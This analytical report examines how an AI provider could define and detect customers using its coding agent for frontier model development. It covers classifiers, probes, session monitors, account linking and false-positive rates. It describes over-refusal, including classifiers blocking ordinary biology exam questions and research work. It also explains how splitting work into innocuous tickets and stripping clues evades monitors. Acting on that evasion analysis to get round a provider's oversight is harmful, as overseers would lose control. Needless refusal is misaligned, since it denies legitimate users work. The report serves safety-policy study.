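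The table below applies each definition to the cases from the start of the report, assuming that whoever applies it knows all the facts. In the subject column, Anthropic's autumn examples count as the complete list. In the user column, the restriction covers only laboratories that train frontier models. The scale column uses the invented threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Case | Subject | Purpose | User | Scale | Effect |
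|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bank | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B: the hospital | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| C: the cloud firm | Restrict if the scheduler handles training | Depends on customers | Allow | Depends on customers | Depends on customers |
| D: the university | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
| E: the chip start-up | Restrict | Allow | Allow | No clear answer | Depends on buyers |
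| F: the rival laboratory | Restrict one ticket of three | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The classifications of the bank and the hospital don't change from one definition to another. Under the June examples, a classifier might have mistaken the hospital's work for pretraining work, because removing duplicates from a large text archive is a typical step in a pretraining pipeline. That would have been an error in applying the definition, since nobody would describe the hospital as developing a frontier model.

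The definitions give different results for the cloud firm because the firm doesn't decide what its computers are used for. A scheduler that restarts training jobs on 5,000 GPUs is distributed training infrastructure by any ordinary reading, so the task list restricts it. Under the definitions by purpose and effect, the answer depends on what the customers do, which the firm may not know. The scale test also depends on the customers. At the speed assumed for case D, 5,000 such GPUs would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over two months if one customer rented them all for a single run, but no run would come close if a hundred customers shared them. A provider could ask the firm who its largest customers are, but it would then be using a definition by user.

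The chip start-up shows how a task list can be stricter than the reason behind it. Its kernel is for a new chip that hardly anyone uses, so the chip is clearly non-standard. But the start-up isn't training a competing model and may never sell to anyone who is. Its work will have no effect on the frontier if it fails, but could have a larger effect than anything else in the table if a leading laboratory buys 100,000 of its chips. That effect would come years after the agent wrote the code, so a definition based on effect can't be used to decide the request when it is made. The task list can be, though it will sometimes block a company that sells to weather services.

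### Academic and safety research

In the table, four of the five definitions allow the university's work, and the fifth is unclear. But the team is building a pretraining pipeline, so the June examples cover its work unless the word "frontier" excludes small models. To apply that exclusion, a classifier would have to work out the model's size, which may not be apparent from the code.

The team also becomes more likely to be restricted as its research gets more ambitious. Researchers who study how models work internally will eventually want to know whether a finding holds for models of the size that people actually use. To find out, the team may need to train across many machines, which would mean asking for help with distributed training infrastructure. The autumn list would restrict that help, even though the team and its purpose haven't changed.

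Critics raised this kind of problem in June. Understanding AI reports a concern that the limit would hinder people who benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that Anthropic was withholding its newest capabilities specifically from AI research and development, but concedes that the stated target is narrower. The published examples support that concession for benchmarking, which appears on neither list, but support it less well for researchers who need to train large models themselves.

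An exemption for safety research would have the same weakness as other definitions by purpose, because any laboratory can describe its project as safety research, sometimes accurately. It is also unclear whether the definition by effect covers the university's work, since a better understanding of what happens inside a model could help people both find dangerous behavior and train the next model more efficiently. Even small runs can matter here, as Scher's evidence suggests that many algorithmic innovations needed little computing.

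### Work divided into harmless-looking parts

Four definitions restrict the work in case F, but the task list allows most of it. One of the rival laboratory's three tickets, about a job that hangs when a machine drops out, concerns distributed training. Another, about a sum that overflows in 16-bit arithmetic, could come from any numerical program. The third, about a data loader that repeats a batch, concerns a pretraining pipeline, so the June examples cover it but the autumn ones don't.

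The four definitions that catch the laboratory all depend on facts it has deliberately left out of its tickets: that its engineers work for a competitor, how big the run is, and what the run is for. The task list is the only definition that a provider can apply to a ticket by itself, and it gives the wrong answer.

Definition by effect also has trouble with work divided into small tasks, even if the customer hides nothing. Suppose that fixing each ticket saves the laboratory half a day. No sensible threshold would restrict that much help with a data loader, but any sensible threshold would restrict the hundred days saved by two hundred such tickets. The definition only works for the total, so it has to apply to a customer over a period of time. Definitions by purpose and by scale have the same problem to some degree, because a single ticket doesn't really have a purpose or a scale apart from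 the project it belongs to.

### Whether the border is too blurred to draw

One could conclude from this that no definition will work. A long series of slightly larger models on slightly more machines separates the bank's fine-tuning job from a frontier pretraining run, and nobody can point to the step where frontier development begins. The frontier also moves, so a run that was near it two years ago no longer is. A laboratory can also split any job into pieces that are each permitted. If so, a provider can only choose between blocking a great deal of ordinary engineering and setting a limit that inconveniences only people who weren't trying to get around it.

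The premises of this argument are mostly true, but the conclusion is too strong. Many useful rules draw a sharp line where the underlying concept has none. Nobody can name the speed at which driving down a street becomes dangerous, but a limit of 30 miles an hour is still useful because drivers can check their speed on the dashboard. The limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but towns accept this because a rule against "dangerous speed" would be harder to follow and enforce.

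A task list can work in the same way. It needs some tasks that frontier developers can't avoid and that few other people do. Splitting one model across thousands of GPUs is a fairly good example, because few teams outside the large AI developers do it. Cleaning text is a bad example, because many other people do it too. Leaving out most of AI research is therefore not a serious problem for the list.

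How much a laboratory loses by getting no help with the listed tasks depends on how much an agent speeds up the rest of its work. Suppose that the listed tasks make up a tenth of the work and that the agent doubles the speed of everything else. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55 of the original time, so the laboratory is about 1.8 times as fast. Without the limit it would be twice as fast, so the limit achieves very little. If the agent instead makes permitted work ten times as fast, the total is 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, and the laboratory is about 5 times as fast instead of 10. This is an application of Amdahl's law. A narrow list would therefore matter more as agents improve, because the tasks without help take up a growing share of the remaining time.

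The calculation overstates the limit's effect because it assumes that the laboratory can't move people to slow tasks and gets no help with them. In practice, a blocked Fable user can turn to a weaker Claude model, and a rival laboratory presumably has its own agents. The share of a tenth is also invented, and nobody outside the laboratories seems to have a good figure for it.

Unlike a driver, who can't avoid a speed limit by splitting up a trip, a laboratory can split the work on a training run into small tickets. A list of restricted tasks should therefore name tasks that remain recognizable in small pieces. A bug in a data loader reveals almost nothing about the larger project, but a kernel for an unusual chip has to use that chip's own instructions, which an engineer can't remove without making the request useless. That would be a good reason for Anthropic to stop naming pretraining pipelines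 and start naming kernels for non-standard chips, though it hasn't explained the change.

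## Detecting the restricted use in requests, sessions and accounts

A provider can recognize a kernel for an unusual chip from a few lines of code, because they contain instructions specific to that chip. Most other AI research work takes more context to recognize, which the provider can look for in a single request, in a whole session (everything the agent reads, writes and runs on one job), or in what an account or organization does over several weeks.

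The rival laboratory's request for help with a job that hangs when a machine drops out might be only two sentences and an error message, which could have come from anyone who runs programs on several machines. During the session, the agent opens the script that starts the job and may find that it runs on 4,000 GPUs. Over a month, the same account might send forty tickets about the same program. The provider learns more at each step, but it also has to read more of its customers' work, and eventually store it.

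### Checking one request

An overview of safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists four main kinds of automatic check: simple content filters, prompted classifiers, classifiers trained for the purpose, and probes. A prompted classifier is a general language model with written instructions for judging a request. A probe uses numbers that the main model computes anyway.

The best public descriptions of trained classifiers come from work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of what is permitted and what is restricted. A language model writes examples of both, and the developers train another model to tell them apart. For AI research, the list might permit fine-tuning on one machine and restrict splitting a pretraining run across a cluster. The developers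 would then need many borderline examples, such as the hospital's duplicate finder and a laboratory's. If two examples differed only in their file names, the classifier could only learn to tell them apart by file name.

A trained classifier scores each request, and the provider flags every request that scores above a cut-off. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by running their classifier on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and choosing the score that only 0.1% of them exceeded. A provider can do this without examples of real restricted requests, but it then doesn't know how many it will miss.

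Anthropic's earlier system checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt check with one that checks the answer together with the prompt, a few words at a time, as the model writes. People hired to break the new system found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the earlier one. Checking code together with its prompt should also help, because a function that adds up numbers from several machines could belong to a weather simulation or a training run, and the prompt may show which.

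Running a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%, and the version that reads prompt and answer together used about 50% more compute than those. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by first checking every exchange with a classifier that uses about a third as much compute, then passing the most suspicious tenth to the better classifier. If the better classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges now takes about 33 + 10 = 43 units instead of 100.

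Probes use even less compute. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In training, the team averaged the probe's output over neighboring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't be enough to flag a conversation. The final system uses a probe as its first stage and takes one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

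A request check can take little compute and run while the model writes, so most users would hardly notice a delay. It also needs little storage because the provider can discard the text after scoring it. Claude Opus 5 has classifiers too, and Anthropic offers that model with zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers.

These classifiers may be less accurate for AI research, because few innocent people ask for detailed help with making a nerve agent, while thousands of programmers ask why a job hangs. Anthropic's help page and its guide for programmers describe what the check on frontier LLM development covers, but not how the company trained it.

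### What the check reads

With a coding agent, the user's message is often a tiny part of what the model reads. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 also cover files, search results, the model's stored memory and material from connectors, which link the model to services such as a company's document store. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block.

This makes it harder to conceal a project by rewording the request. The rival laboratory's engineers may remove the project's name from a ticket, but the agent will still read it if it appears in a comment at the top of the file. The same coverage can also flag ordinary work. A programmer at the bank might keep an article on distributed training in the project folder, and the agent might open it while looking for something else. Flagged text also stays in the conversation, so a user who switches back to Fable after a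 block may trigger the check again.

Anthropic's first version of the limit was invisible to users, partly for accuracy. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly". If that is right, making the check visible was fairer to users but probably made it harder to avoid flagging their legitimate work.

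Some relevant facts can't be learned from a request, however well it is read. For AI research, these are usually the size of the project and who will use the result. Anthropic has the same problem in cybersecurity, where a hired tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. It wrote that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

### Following a whole session

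A session monitor is a second model that reads the record of an agent's work and scores how suspicious it is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes such monitors by three design choices: which part of the record the monitor sees, how often it gives a score, and what it scores. A monitor might look only at the agent's latest action, reread everything so far, or use one model to pick out relevant passages and another to judge them.

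Rereading takes more computation as sessions grow. In a session with 200 steps of equal length, a monitor that reads each step once reads 200 steps' worth of text. One that rereads the whole record after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps' worth, about a hundred times as much. The provider can avoid much of this work by storing the results of earlier reading. It can also check only after every twentieth step, which reduces the total to 1,100, but the agent may then complete 19 more steps before anyone notices a problem. Holding each step until the monitor has finished would prevent this but slow down every customer.

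To test such monitors, Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 artificial session records. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of innocuous requests, usually about seven. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The benchmark also has harmless sessions for comparison.

Of the 17 monitor set-ups the team tried, those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on work divided into separate requests. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Reading a whole session can evidently reveal a goal that the separate requests don't.

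The monitors were much worse at recognizing when the work turned harmful. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each record between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On divided work, all the monitors did poorly at raising their first flag within this stretch. Earlier flags interrupt work that is still harmless, and later ones come when the user already has what they wanted. A provider restricting AI research would face the same difficulty, since it can't take back a working kernel once the user has it.

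AI research is likely to be harder to detect than the misuse in this benchmark. One benchmark session ends with the agent mailing stolen passwords to an attacker, which is unmistakable once it happens. A session that trains a model has no such moment and might end with a graph of falling loss, which looks much the same for the university as for the rival laboratory. In addition, a language model generated the benchmark's records by simulating the agent and its tools, and real engineering sessions are longer and messier.

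### Signals that could separate a hospital from a rival laboratory

A coding agent often runs its commands on the customer's computers. The provider then receives only text, such as the contents of files the agent opens, the commands it issues and their output. The full dataset, the trained parameters and the GPUs stay with the customer. The table below lists signals that could distinguish the hospital in case B from the rival laboratory in case F, and how much of each reaches the provider.

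| Signal | Hospital | Rival laboratory | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | One server or a few | Thousands of GPUs | Machine counts in scripts and error logs, but not the machines themselves |
| Data volume | Gigabytes of notes | Terabytes of web text | Sample files, folder listings and the design of the program, but rarely the full data |
| Model configuration file | None | Number of layers, width and other settings | The file, if the agent opens it, but not later changes |
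| Target chip | An ordinary processor | GPUs or special AI chips | Chip-specific instructions and libraries in the code |
| Results | Number of duplicates removed | Loss curves and test scores | Only what the agent reads or the user pastes in |
| Account | A hospital | A laboratory, a contractor or an unknown firm | Payment details, network addresses and whatever the customer has declared |

The two kinds of work can differ greatly in data volume. Two million hospital notes of 3,000 characters each come to about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Ten trillion tokens at roughly four characters each come to 40 terabytes, almost 7,000 times as much. Even an agent that sees only a few sample files has to know that the program will run on many machines. But search engines handle similar volumes, so a large volume can rule out a hospital without establishing that the customer trains models.

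A configuration file is more specific. In the usual language model design, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the number of values the model keeps for each token. A file with 16 layers and a width of 2,048 describes a model with about 0.8 billion parameters, close to the university's. A file with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 describes one with about 64 billion. The provider can calculate this instantly, but it can't confirm that the file belongs to the final run.

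The target chip is weak evidence by itself, since weather services and film studios also use GPUs. Logs may be better evidence of scale, because a fault that appears only on thousands of GPUs usually produces messages from many of them, and the agent may have to read those messages to find the cause. Sessions for the laboratory's other tickets may contain less evidence. For example, to fix a sum that overflows in 16-bit arithmetic, the agent might need to read only one short function, so the session would be no more informative than the request.

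Signals would be more useful in combination. The cloud firm in case C has thousands of GPUs but no model configuration of its own, while the university has a model configuration but only eight GPUs. A check that required both a large model and a large cluster would flag neither, but would still flag the laboratory if the agent encountered both facts together. Anthropic's help page lists restricted tasks rather than signals like these, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's checks combine them.

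The provider can't tell from any session how long a run lasted after the agent started it, or whether anyone used the code.

### Grouping conversations by topic

To see patterns across many sessions, a provider needs to summarize them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. The system then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups nearby embeddings. Finally, a model titles each group and arranges the groups under broader headings.

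Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Clio runs after conversations end, so it doesn't delay users. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Tamkin and colleagues designed the research version to avoid exposing individual customers. The model leaves identifying details out of its summaries, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and another model removes any group description that still contains private information. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company never uses this version to analyze a specific person or customer. The research version could estimate how common help with distributed training is, but it couldn't help find the rival laboratory.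 If the laboratory's engineers were the only people asking about some unusual fault, Clio would discard their group.

Anthropic uses a different version for safety work, which keeps the small groups and lets a few authorized employees trace its results to individual accounts. This version found a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when staff looked into the accounts, they concluded that the activity was coordinated and removed the accounts. Staff also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

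Clio can also reveal mistakes in other classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's ratings with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two generally agreed, but the classifiers flagged several groups of harmless programming questions that touched on security at high rates. A provider that limits AI research could check groups such as "remove duplicate records" in the same way, and might find that it was blocking hospitals from removing duplicate patient records.

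Clio is less useful for finding a rival laboratory. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish what a user intends and isn't suited to detecting rare behavior, since it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. Frontier laboratories are a tiny part of any provider's customers, and often only their intentions distinguish their requests from ordinary software engineering.

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of usage reports from Anthropic (2026), sorts requests to the coding agent Claude Code into groups such as backend architecture, API debugging and data storage. At weekends these groups become less common and "AI agent design" becomes more common. The "AI agent design" requests may well come mostly from people building products on top of existing models, although the name suggests AI research.

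### Linking sessions and accounts

Topic groups are useful for investigations after the fact, but to stop work spread over many sessions, the provider has to connect those sessions while the work is going on. One way is to keep a running record of what each user has obtained. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose listing the components of each kind of misuse and flagging any user whose sessions together have produced enough of them. For frontier development, the components might be a large-scale data loader, a distributed training program and a system for restarting failed runs. The university could eventually collect small versions of all three, so the list would have to specify their scale.

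A provider can also look for connections between accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. It calls a language model only when a request looks suspicious or its group has accumulated enough evidence across sessions. The model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one operation.

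Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated cyberattacks mixed into harmless agent traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. The new system also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for around 99% of traffic. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, which is a concern because a real provider has far more than 100 ordinary conversations for every one it wants to find.

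The approach also depends on each piece of the work looking at least slightly suspicious. Parts of a cyberattack often do, but a request to fix a data loader that repeats a batch doesn't. Grouping by similarity would put the rival laboratory's ticket alongside tickets from banks, students and weather services, and a model that read them together would find only a common bug. To detect AI research, a provider would do better to group requests by signs of a shared owner, such as payment details or recurring pieces of the same private program.

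Both kinds of linking require the provider to store information about its customers, so they intrude on privacy much more than a request check does. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Fable models, for safety monitoring. That might just be long enough for Case F, which extends over several weeks, but a pretraining project can last many months. To link work over that time, the provider would have to keep the text, or some summary of it, for longer.

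Many companies don't want a supplier to store their source code. Anthropic plans to offer them Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run the automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. This would probably make it harder to compare one customer's work with another's, which is needed to find a laboratory that uses several accounts. Until the safeguards are available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention.

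### How Anthropic traced distillation

The closest real example of account-level detection concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

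MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three sought Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would provide training examples. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is a way to produce rewards for reinforcement learning.

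Anthropic says it detected the campaigns using classifiers for suspicious prompts, what it calls behavioral fingerprinting, and tools that look for coordinated activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had synchronized traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. The company then worked out who was behind each campaign by comparing network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which confirmed some of the attributions.

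The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans, and later saw the company launch the model it had been training. This evidence of the campaign's purpose is unusually good, and very little of it came from reading individual prompts.

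Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer with a coding agent could easily exceed. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it examined the accounts together and found tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts, all directed at the same few skills.

Anthropic's account of the episode has some weaknesses as evidence. The company is both the accuser and the only source for most of the details, and it used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. It also doesn't estimate how many campaigns it missed or how many innocent user accounts it wrongly linked to one. Still, the episode shows that a provider can trace some kinds of AI development to a particular laboratory, even when the laboratory is trying to avoid detection.

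### Why research coding leaves a fainter pattern

A laboratory that wants to distill Claude needs a great many of its answers as training data, in a consistent form and on the subjects it wants its own model to learn. An engineer who wants a data loader fixed needs one correct answer. The engineer's next request is about a different problem, and the number of requests depends on how many problems come up.

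A provider can also infer the purpose of distillation prompts by looking at them together, because there are few ordinary reasons to request step-by-step reasoning on thousands of unrelated problems. It can infer less from forty bug reports in a month, which most software companies send in the course of ordinary work. Anthropic's help page for Fable lists distillation and frontier LLM development as separate categories of blocked request.

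Anthropic had another advantage in February. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its rules whatever they were used for. A rival laboratory in a country where Claude is available could open one account in its own name and pay by invoice. Its coordination, payment methods and network addresses would all be normal, and only the nature of its work would break the terms.

Coding leaves one trace that distillation doesn't. The forty tickets in a month all concern the same program, so function names and file structures recur from session to session. A provider that kept enough of these sessions could assemble a fairly complete picture of the project, including facts about its scale that no single ticket contains. That may be the most promising way to recognize case F, but the provider would have to study a customer's private code closely. It would have to study the bank's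 and the hospital's code too, because it wouldn't yet know which customer was the laboratory.

Dividing restricted work into pieces makes it harder to recognize at every level. A request check covers only one piece and a session monitor covers only one job, while account-level monitoring misses whatever happens under accounts that the provider hasn't connected. If a customer uses several providers, each sees only its own share. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio could miss requests spread across different models.

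Providers could respond by sharing information. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Network addresses and payment patterns are relatively easy to share, but recognizing a pretraining project from its parts would require providers to share descriptions of what customers are building, often with those customers' competitors. Even complete cooperation would cover only models that providers host, because a laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't send its requests to a provider.

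## Measuring errors and setting the threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it estimated that its limit on frontier LLM development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (original system card, quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). A check that fires so rarely probably won't bother the bank or the hospital often. But the estimate doesn't show how many of the affected uses really were frontier development, or how much frontier development got through.

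### What the traffic estimate leaves out

The passage doesn't specify whether "traffic" means requests, sessions or tokens. If it means sessions, the check would flag 300 out of 1,000,000. The table below gives three situations that would each produce 300 flags. The other numbers are assumptions or calculated from them. In each row, 20,000 of the sessions are legitimate machine learning work, and all the wrong flags are on those sessions.

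| Restricted sessions | Right flags | Wrong flags | Recall | Precision | Legitimate machine learning sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 290 | 100% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 220 | 80% | 27% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 290 | 10 | 29% | 97% | 0.05% |

With 10 restricted sessions, the check catches all of them, but almost all of its flags are wrong. With 1,000, its flags are nearly always right, but it misses most of the restricted sessions. Anthropic's estimate is consistent with both cases because it includes neither the base rate nor the recall. It also averages over all customers, most of whom do no machine learning and are very unlikely to be wrongly flagged.

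The share of organizations affected also doesn't show how much of their work the limit affects or how accurate the flags are. Suppose that all the affected traffic, 0.03% of the total, came from 0.1% of organizations. If they were average users, they would produce 0.1% of the traffic, and the limit would affect 30% of their work. If they were heavy users who produced 3% of the traffic, it would affect 1%. Concentration isn't evidence of accuracy, because few organizations do large-scale machine learning of any kind, so wrong flags would be concentrated too.

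The estimate is also out of date, because it applied to the hidden version of the limit, which Anthropic replaced within days. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company said hidden safeguards had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". After the change, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The revised system card no longer includes the estimate. It says Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterward.

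Anthropic also reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, as quoted in Interconnects. This figure doesn't cover the hidden limit on AI development, because that limit didn't cause fallbacks.

### What it costs to catch more

In the middle row, 100 sessions in a million are restricted. Of the 300 flags, 80 are right and 220 are wrong, so nearly three quarters of the flags interrupt legitimate work. The false positive rate, the share of all legitimate sessions that the check flags, is only 0.022%. For machine learning sessions it is 1.1%, or 50 times as high, because they make up a fiftieth of the traffic and account for all the false positives.

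Now suppose the provider lowers the cut-off score to catch 95% of restricted sessions, and the false positive rate rises to 0.1%. That is still low, and is the rate Cunningham and colleagues allowed on ordinary chat when they set their own cut-off. The check flags 95 sessions correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Precision falls to 9%, and the check flags 5% of legitimate machine learning sessions.

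The change catches 15 more restricted sessions but wrongly flags about 780 more legitimate ones, or 52 for each additional restricted session caught. It is therefore worth making only if missing a restricted session does at least 52 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a legitimate one.

The usual ways of reporting a classifier's accuracy can hide this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses two measures: the missed-attack rate, which is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier lets through, and the benign pass rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it lets through. At the first cut-off these would be 20% and 99.98%, and at the second 5% and 99.9%. Anyone who saw only those figures would probably choose the second. Neither measure depends on the base rate, so they are useful for comparing classifiers on the same kind of input, but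 they can't predict how often a flag will be right. For that, one needs

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *b* is the base rate. At the first cut-off, *r* is 0.8, *f* is 0.00022 and *b* is 0.0001, which gives 27%. If restricted sessions were ten times as common, the same classifier would have a precision of 78%. A provider could see something like that in a country where a national AI laboratory is one of its main customers.

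The right cut-off also depends on how much harm a miss could do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. Failing to flag a session in which a rival works on its data loader might save the rival half a day. That difference is a reason to accept more misses in AI research than in biology, at least when each session is considered on its own.

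Low recall may also be enough to notice a laboratory, though not to block its work. With a recall of 29%, the chance of missing 20 restricted sessions in a row is 0.71²⁰, or about 0.1%, if the misses are independent. But the misses might well be correlated. The engineers in case F remove the same clues from every ticket, so a check that misses one ticket is likely to miss the next.

### How errors add up in long runs

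Wrong flags on legitimate users add up in the same way. A coding agent sends the model a new request at almost every step, and a long job can take hundreds. If each request has a 0.02% chance of a wrong flag and the errors are independent, 9.5% of 500-request jobs would get at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰). For 5,000-request jobs, the figure is 63%.

Real errors tend to cluster. If a file in the project folder triggers the check once, it will probably trigger it again, while another project may never trigger it. Clustering reduces the number of jobs affected but makes those jobs harder to finish.

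Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports results on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. A weaker model completed under 1% of the turns, but it completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs. The most likely cause is the cybersecurity check, since Fable 5.1 blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs. The result therefore provides little evidence about the check on AI development, but it shows that a low rate per turn can mislead someone who needs the whole job done.

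A better measure for agents is the share of harmless tasks with at least one unnecessary refusal. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) uses it to compare defenses on 50 harmless tasks. MAGE wrongly refused at some point in 3 of 10 database tasks and 2 of 10 terminal tasks, while the paper's own method had no wrong refusals. However, 50 tasks is a small sample. By a common rule, if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 6%.

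Single-question tests can also miss errors that appear only once the agent is working. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals outside its biosecurity tests came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. In 40% of these cases, the agent had opened a file format used for gene-activity data, so the data may have triggered the check.

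### What Anthropic has reported since

As of September 2026, Anthropic's guide for programmers lists frontier LLM development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives". The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists the same categories as having the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic uses these statements to explain why it charges for requests that the checks in these categories block before any output, so it has some reason to be careful. Only Anthropic can see all the flags, so these statements are the best available evidence that the check seldom affects ordinary users.

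It doesn't establish much about precision. A check that fires 300 times in a million sessions can produce at most 300 wrong flags, so the number of wrong flags is low even if 290 of the 300 are wrong. "Lowest" only compares the category with others, such as cybersecurity, where the same page warns of high fallback rates.

The statements also depend on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Biology is another of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, yet many requests about drug design and virology trigger a fallback in Fable 5 and 5.1, and the help page doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research. Most people who design drugs are doing legitimate work, but Anthropic evidently doesn't count their blocked requests as false positives, because it means to block them and the Fable 5.1 card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended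 to block".

If the university in case D asked for help with distributed training, which is on the restricted list, flagging the request might not count as an error under that definition either. A system could therefore have a low false positive rate and still regularly block academic researchers.

The system card for Fable 5 includes a test relevant to users close to the limit. Anthropic gave its models single requests for coding help with a clear application to AI safety research and counted the refusals. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model the company had tested. Fable 5, which has more safeguards, refused slightly more often, but still less often than all older models.

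This is good news for safety researchers with short, clearly labeled requests, but it is weaker evidence about agents, which read whole projects and often get no explanation of what the work is for. The result also presumably dates from when the limit was hidden, because the list of changes that Anthropic published with the revised card doesn't include a new run of this test. The hidden limit made answers less effective instead of causing refusals, so a count of refusals wouldn't detect it.

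Anthropic publishes more about its cybersecurity checks. The Fable 5.1 card reports the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag, and the classifiers reach the maximum score on that test. To measure errors on legitimate work, Anthropic took a sample of real cybersecurity traffic, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many the classifiers blocked. They blocked significantly fewer sessions on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but more than on Claude Opus 5. The card has no corresponding section for AI development.

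### What outside tests have covered

People outside Anthropic have also tested Fable's classifiers, mainly on biology and cybersecurity. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
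|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. MMLU also has a machine learning subject, but the test didn't include it.

Exam questions might not have revealed much about machine learning anyway, judging by the computer security result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in Vals AI's own tests. Vals AI is a company that tests models. The cybersecurity check seems to be triggered by practical work rather than textbook knowledge. If the same is true of the check on AI development, a tester would have to measure it by giving the agent real engineering tasks.

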